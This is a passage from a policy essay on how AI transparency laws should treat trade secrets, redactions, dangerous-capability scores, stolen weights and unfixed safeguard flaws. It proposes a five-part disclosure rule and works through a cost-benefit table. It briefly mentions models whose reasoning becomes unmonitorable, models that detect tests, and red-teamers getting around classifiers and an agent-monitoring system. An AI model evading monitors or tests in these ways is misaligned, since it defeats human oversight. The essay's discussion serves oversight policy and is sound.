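For the second, a law could borrow the European rule and let employees go public after a deadline or when the danger is imminent. Europe's three-month deadline is too long for AI because a developer can release or replace a model in that time, so 30 days might be better. The employee should disclose only what people need to understand the danger, and the privilege should never cover model weights, weapon instructions or unfixed security flaws. If the Attorney General ignored the engineer, she could tell a journalist that the model had completed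 14 of the 20 steps, but not how she got it to do so.

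## A workable line, tested on cases

Under the privilege proposed for employees, the engineer could reveal her model's score but not the instructions that raised it. The same distinction could decide what developers have to publish, but outsiders can't apply it to passages they haven't read.

### An exception or a steward

Hattingh proposed two changes to the AI transparency bills of 2025. The first is a clause that bars redactions for trade secrecy where disclosure is "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer could still redact a passage that would help someone build a weapon, because the clause restricts only trade secret redactions. Legislators could add specific rules, such as always exempting model weights from disclosure and requiring enough detail about safety tests for readers to judge them.

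The second change would let the state contest redactions. The developer would send its redactions and reasons to the Attorney General, who would check them against the new standard. If the Attorney General objected, the developer could defend the redaction or suggest another way to inform the public, and would then publish the revised document. Legislators could make these reviews mandatory or optional, and could assign them to an independent body.

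Hattingh considers the exception more important than the review, because it would stop developers from forming an expectation of permanent secrecy that they could later use in a takings claim. It would also be a light burden, because unless someone contested a redaction, it would apply only when the developer itself concluded that the public needed the secret, that no other wording would do and that it had no other ground for redacting. But relying on the developer's own judgment weakens the exception, since few companies will reach that conclusion about their own secrets if nobody checks.

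In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin (2026) expect exceptions of this kind to be uncertain, over-inclusive and ineffective. Hattingh's clause could cause trouble if, for example, a developer has a secret rule for removing papers on engineering viruses from its training data. One lawyer could argue that the public can't judge the risk without seeing the rule, and another that an assessor's opinion of it is enough. If a court sided with the first, the developer would have to publish a valuable method that very few people would read.

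Keller and Aplin argue that the public's right to know is dynamic and driven by the public, and that third-party participation and "public-interest stewardship" would better protect it. A steward might, for example, hold developers' evidence in confidence and answer questions from journalists, researchers and patients' groups. If criminals found a new way to misuse models, people could ask the steward about it the next day without waiting for legislators to amend a statute.

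But a steward that relied on developers' goodwill would have the same weaknesses as a voluntary assessor. And if it concluded that the public needed a particular secret, someone would still need the legal power to publish it, which Hattingh's exception could provide as a last resort. Publication would be "necessary" less often if the steward's own account were better.

Either approach has to deal with a problem that Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan (2025) see as central in *Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox*. The main way to find out whether a secret is harmful is to let outsiders examine it, but wide disclosure would destroy the secret even if it turned out to be harmless. In their hypothetical example, a music service's secret algorithm for choosing songs might just please listeners, or it might steer them away from independent artists. They doubt that agencies could do the examining,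 since the Federal Trade Commission has ten people to handle more than 1,500 information requests a year. They conclude that limits designed for particular kinds of information are the most promising option.

### A rule in five parts

A limit designed for frontier AI could work like this:

1. Developers publish their findings about risks and safeguards.
2. They may keep secret the methods that make their models more capable.
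3. They show a regulator or outside assessor any method needed to judge the findings, and that reader tells the public whether the conclusions depend on it.
4. They may withhold details that would help an attacker, but only for that reason.
5. They must justify each claim to secrecy, others can contest it, and it expires.

Findings include test scores, failure rates, incidents and known flaws, even if a rival would like to know them. The memo about the skipped safety test would count as a finding, because it reveals a gap in the evidence and contains no method. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which first set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, makes the main argument for publishing findings. It argues that governments, journalists, researchers and civil society can hold a company to account much more easily together than alone.

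The most serious objection is that developers will avoid tests whose results they would have to publish. Suppose a developer thinks a new test has a 10% chance of revealing a problem, and the release delay needed to fix it would cost $200 million. The test then has an expected cost of $20 million, ignoring what an undetected flaw might cost later. A $1 million fine for skipping the test, the most SB 53 allows per violation, wouldn't change that calculation, but a ban on releasing the model until the developer reported the result would.

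A ban can cover only tests that somebody has thought to require. To encourage developers to invent others, a law could give them perhaps 60 days to fix a problem found in a voluntary test before they had to publish it, as long as they told the regulator immediately. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that companies are more open with reviewers who agree to keep their findings confidential. They also warn that a developer could point to a competitor's worse results to argue that its own safeguards are good enough. That will probably happen, but publication would also embarrass the competitor.

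Capability methods deserve more protection. Developers invest in them partly because they can keep them secret, and publication would give them to companies with weaker safeguards and to foreign developers that disclose nothing in return. Findings are much less useful to those foreign developers, because a model's failure rate doesn't show them how to train one. A government can also make the rules fairer by applying them to every model sold in its territory, wherever the developer is based, though they would not cover foreign companies that sell only elsewhere.

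Sometimes the method that makes a model more capable also creates the danger. For example, a training technique might make a model much better at programming but make its written reasoning useless to the people monitoring it. The developer should publicly disclose that monitoring has become less reliable and keep the technique secret. The regulator could privately warn any other developer it knows is using the same technique.

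Outsiders can often check a finding without seeing the method. Buccafusco and colleagues recommend black-box testing, in which a tester gives an algorithm chosen inputs and studies the outputs. Anyone with access to a released model can do this. It works less well if the model can detect the test, and the public can't use it on a model that the developer keeps for itself. Levine, in *Trade Secrets with Secrets*, adds that disclosing secret information about an AI system, unlike disclosing a fracking formula, doesn't necessarily reveal how the system works. Developers can therefore often disclose something useful without disclosing everything.

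When outsiders do need the method, an assessor can read it for them. METR already tells readers whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but it has to negotiate that right. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though both had publicly endorsed their editorial independence. A statute should therefore guarantee the assessor's right to say that a conclusion depends on hidden evidence. It should also require frequent reviews. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts proposal for independent evaluations every four months, which would catch models that an annual audit could miss.

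A regulator that works confidentially can also be unfair to smaller companies. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) observes that the White House's framework for reviewing frontier models is secret and that only big companies have read it. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A regulator has good reasons to keep a developer's evidence confidential, but hardly any to hide the standards it uses to judge that evidence.

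Security information needs a separate rule because instructions for an attack can stay dangerous long after they lose their commercial value. But developers may relabel trade secrets as security information once trade secret claims become harder to make. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also warns that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. Developers should have to tell the regulator what kind of attacker could use the passage they want to withhold, and how. The regulator should reject the claim if only a competitor could exploit the passage.

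### Who checks the claims

Somebody has to read these justifications, but California has no systematic way to verify compliance, according to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Buccafusco and colleagues think that deciding whether a secret is harmful could take a team of scholars weeks or months, which would be far too slow for an agency that supervises thousands of companies.

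Checking every redaction is much more realistic for frontier AI. Suppose five developers each make 200 redactions a year, and an official needs half a day to check one. That is 500 days of work. If 20 difficult redactions each need three experts for six weeks, they add another 1,800 days. At 220 working days a year, the work would take ten or eleven people. They would be expensive, but a state as large as California could afford them.

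Buccafusco and colleagues also consider requiring anyone who requests a secret to post a bond, which the company would keep if the secret turned out to be harmless. They recognize that nonprofits often couldn't afford the bond. It would also penalize requesters for getting good news, even though a hospital, for example, benefits from learning that its model is safe. It would be better to charge the developer for the review when its secrecy claim fails, because this would discourage weak claims without making strong ones more expensive.

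Chemical secrecy claims can last ten years before a company has to renew them. One year would be a better starting point for AI methods, with renewal if the developer can show that rivals still don't know the method. Expiry also helps with conflicting legal advice. Musser tells legislators not to promise secrecy, to avoid takings claims, while Baker Botts tells companies not to assume that an agency will protect their secrets without explicit assurances. If both follow it, developers will tell the regulator as little as they can. A promise of confidentiality for a fixed period, with stated exceptions, gives developers something to rely on without implying permanent secrecy.

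An expiry date should work differently for security claims. The regulator should review them every year, but it shouldn't publish instructions for a weapon merely because a developer missed a deadline.

None of this stops a developer from publishing 200 pages of boilerplate about its commitment to safety, with very little to redact. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes the worry that governments will settle for "transparency washing", in which companies disclose more but nothing else changes. The best defense is to ask questions that need a specific answer. Charnock and colleagues would ask what share of the changes to a developer's training process a human expert reviews. If the answer falls from 60% to 40% in three months, readers can see that experts are reviewing a smaller share of changes, however vague the rest of the report is. A developer could still lie or count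 generously, so the assessor would need to check the records behind the number.

### Choosing the audience

Some information doesn't fit neatly into any category. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes the EU's AI Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to regulators, which carries different risks. A simple test based on that difference is to widen the audience only while the added safety value exceeds the added commercial loss and hazard, where hazard is the harm that attackers or reckless developers could do with the information.

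Suppose a developer has a secret technique for drawing out a model's full ability in weapons tests. If everyone knew it, the developer would lose $30 million in business, and misuse would cause $12 million in expected harm. Sharing it with an assessor or regulator would cause these losses only if the recipient leaked it. Assume the chance of a leak is 2% for the assessor and 5% for the regulator.

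Suppose also that the assessor would prevent $20 million in expected harm by catching weak tests. The regulator would prevent another $6 million, and publication another $10 million, because outside researchers would notice mistakes that the others missed. The table shows the effect of adding each audience, in millions of dollars.

| Audience added | Added safety value | Added commercial loss | Added hazard | Net benefit |
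|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | 20 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| Regulator | 6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Public | 10 | 27.9 | 11.2 | −29.1 |

The last row covers 93% of the total losses because the rows above it already count the other 7%. The developer should show the technique to the assessor and the regulator but not publish it.

The risk of leaks is a weaker objection than it seems. In this example, the developer would have a good reason to refuse only if the regulator's chance of leaking exceeded 6 ÷ 42, or about 14%. Government agencies do get hacked, and METR had two security incidents in 2026. But a small chance of a leak justifies secrecy only if the leak would be very costly, and model weights are the clearest example. If losing them would cost $10 billion, even a 2% chance of a leak is an expected loss of $200 million.

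The answer changes if rivals discover the technique themselves. The commercial loss from publication might then fall to $1 million, and the hazard to $4 million because some attackers would have found the technique too. Publication would add about $4.7 million in costs and $10 million in safety value, so the developer should publish. Publication would also be worthwhile at the original cost of about $39 million if the assessor and regulator understood so little that publishing would prevent $45 million in harm.

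The test can also stop too early. Suppose the regulator has no competent staff, so showing it the technique does more harm than good. Publishing the technique might still be worthwhile, because outside researchers could do the work that the regulator can't. Whoever applies the test should therefore consider the wider audiences before settling on a narrow one.

The numbers will always be rough, and the developer has a reason to exaggerate its loss. Some of the $30 million would go to competitors, so it isn't all a loss to society. The main social cost is that developers might invest less in such techniques later. Hattingh points out that people sometimes recognize a danger only after information becomes public, as when researchers discover that a listed ingredient is toxic. The estimated benefit of publication should therefore allow for discoveries that nobody can predict.

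Nobody outside the company can make these estimates without seeing the information. Developers should therefore disclose anything that bears on safety to an assessor or regulator by default, and should have to argue for any exception. The test is most useful for deciding whether to disclose the information more widely.

### Scores and the tests behind them

A dangerous-capability score is a finding, so the developer should publish it, along with the test conditions that readers need to interpret it. OpenAI has already promised something close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its commitment to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasons for a major deployment. But OpenAI allows itself to redact or summarize results to protect intellectual property. Under the five-part rule, it could redact or summarize the method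 but not the score.

Scores for unreleased models are a harder case because publishing them would show rivals what is coming. Charnock and colleagues list major differences between a developer's internal and public models among their four most important disclosures. They also note that Anthropic disclosed its Mythos model's large jump in hacking ability, with detailed test results, before release. The regulator should get such a score at once. Publication could wait a few weeks if the developer needs time to strengthen its safeguards, but it should not wait for a launch date that the developer can keep postponing.

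Publishing a breakdown of the score can create a new hazard. A developer can safely report that a model completed 14 of 20 steps towards a biological weapon, but if the developer also names the six steps the model failed, someone planning an attack would know which steps they need other help with. The developer should give that list to the assessor and publish only the total.

Hattingh's clause and the five-part rule may give different answers in one case, that of a new testing method that a rival could copy from a one-sentence description. Hattingh's clause would require the developer to publish the method if the public couldn't otherwise understand the risk. Under the five-part rule, the method would go to an assessor, who would tell readers how much the result depends on it. That is a real loss for outside researchers, who might have spotted a flaw in the test.

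A rival that copied a developer's safety test would test its own models better, which would benefit everyone except the developer that paid for the work. A safety test differs in this way from a method of training a stronger model. If competitors had to share the cost of developing the test, as they do under pesticide law, the developer would keep some of its reward until the secrecy claim expired and the method became public.

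The rule gives no clear answer when the same method both tests a model and improves it. A procedure that finds the tasks a model fails can also supply training data for those tasks, so a developer would call it a capability method while a researcher would call it a safety test. Under the audience test, the procedure would probably stay confidential as long as it gave the developer a large advantage, but people could reasonably disagree about how large the advantage is.

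### Compute and research acceleration

It is easy to justify publishing whether training compute passes the legal threshold and giving the regulator the count in confidence. It is harder to decide what to publish about how a developer divides its computing power between its customers and its own research. Charnock and colleagues want to know what share of the computing used to run models internally goes to those that do the company's most sensitive work, including AI research. A rising share could be an early sign that AI is taking over that research.

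They also warn that the figure could expose a company's strategy, and that competitors that saw a sudden increase might rush to match it. They suggest publishing a high-level or normalized figure. For example, if a developer's internal models used 200,000 chip-hours in one quarter and 320,000 in the next, it could report that an index had risen from 100 to 160. Rivals would see the growth but not the amount, although anyone who later learned one of the real figures could calculate the other. The index also wouldn't keep competitors from rushing to match the increase, because they would still see it. Delaying publication by a few months might help, but it would make the warning less useful.

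Evidence that AI is accelerating a developer's research is the hardest of the six cases. The estimated speed-up and its range are findings, so the developer should publish them. But a description of a bottleneck in that research is both a finding about risk and a guide to building stronger models, so the first two parts of the rule conflict over whether to publish it.

The audience test doesn't settle whether to publish the bottleneck or keep it secret, because nobody can honestly estimate the effects precisely enough. Telling a government might achieve very little, or it might give the government several extra months to prepare for a dangerous change. Publishing could do anything from helping one rival slightly to speeding up every laboratory in the world. The case for telling at least one government is still strong.

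It is less clear which governments should know. The acceleration could affect every country, and Byrne's request shows that legislators outside the United States will ask. If ten governments hold copies and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Governments could reduce the risk by reading the evidence at the developer's offices or by appointing one assessor they all trust. But they would then have to accept an account that some would have preferred to check themselves.

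The public can have useful information about oversight in the meantime. For example, publishing the share of training changes that a human expert reviews would show whether people are keeping up with the AI systems, without revealing how to remove a bottleneck.

### Stolen weights and unfixed flaws

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't plausibly call the theft a trade secret, because the weights are valuable to a rival but news of the theft is mostly just embarrassing. Yet *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (Skadden, 2025) summarizes SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which is so narrow that it could let a developer that knew criminals had its best model stay silent until someone got hurt. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they are unlikely to know about a theft. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs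 to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Under the five-part rule, the developer would tell the regulator about the theft within hours, and other developers soon afterwards, because the same thieves might try them next. The public should know within days which model the thieves took and what it can do without safeguards. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters, so a bank might need to prepare for better hacking attempts even if it has never been a customer. The developer could keep secret how the thieves got in until it had fixed the weakness. Investigators might also need a short delay in disclosure to keep the thieves from destroying evidence, but someone outside the company should have to approve it.

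The rule is less helpful when the developer isn't sure what happened. Suppose its logs show a large unexplained transfer, with a 30% chance that it contained the weights. If developers announced every such event, about seven in ten announcements would be false alarms, and people would start to ignore them. The developer should tell the regulator about the suspicion immediately. When to tell the public depends on how dangerous the model is, and a 30% chance may be more than enough to justify an announcement if the model can help make a biological weapon.

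A developer should share the details of an unpatched weakness in a safeguard with people who can help fix it. METR lists a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers received non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. In these cases, keeping information from the testers would have left the systems weaker.

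The developer should also warn any competitor whose safeguards might have the same flaw. Customers who can protect themselves need to know what the weakness could do to them. As with ordinary software flaws, the technical details can wait until the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The regulator should set that deadline.

The rule works poorly for a flaw that nobody can fix. If people have already downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't force them to install an update, so waiting for a patch may protect nobody. Publishing the details would help researchers look for a defense but would also help attackers. The law professor Christopher Morten, whose work Buccafusco and colleagues discuss, suggests that agencies give selected users access to corporate secrets under agreements that restrict how the secrets are used. An agency could give the details to vetted researchers on those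 terms and tell the public what the flaw allows. If the researchers found no defense, users would at least know to keep the model away from anything it could damage.
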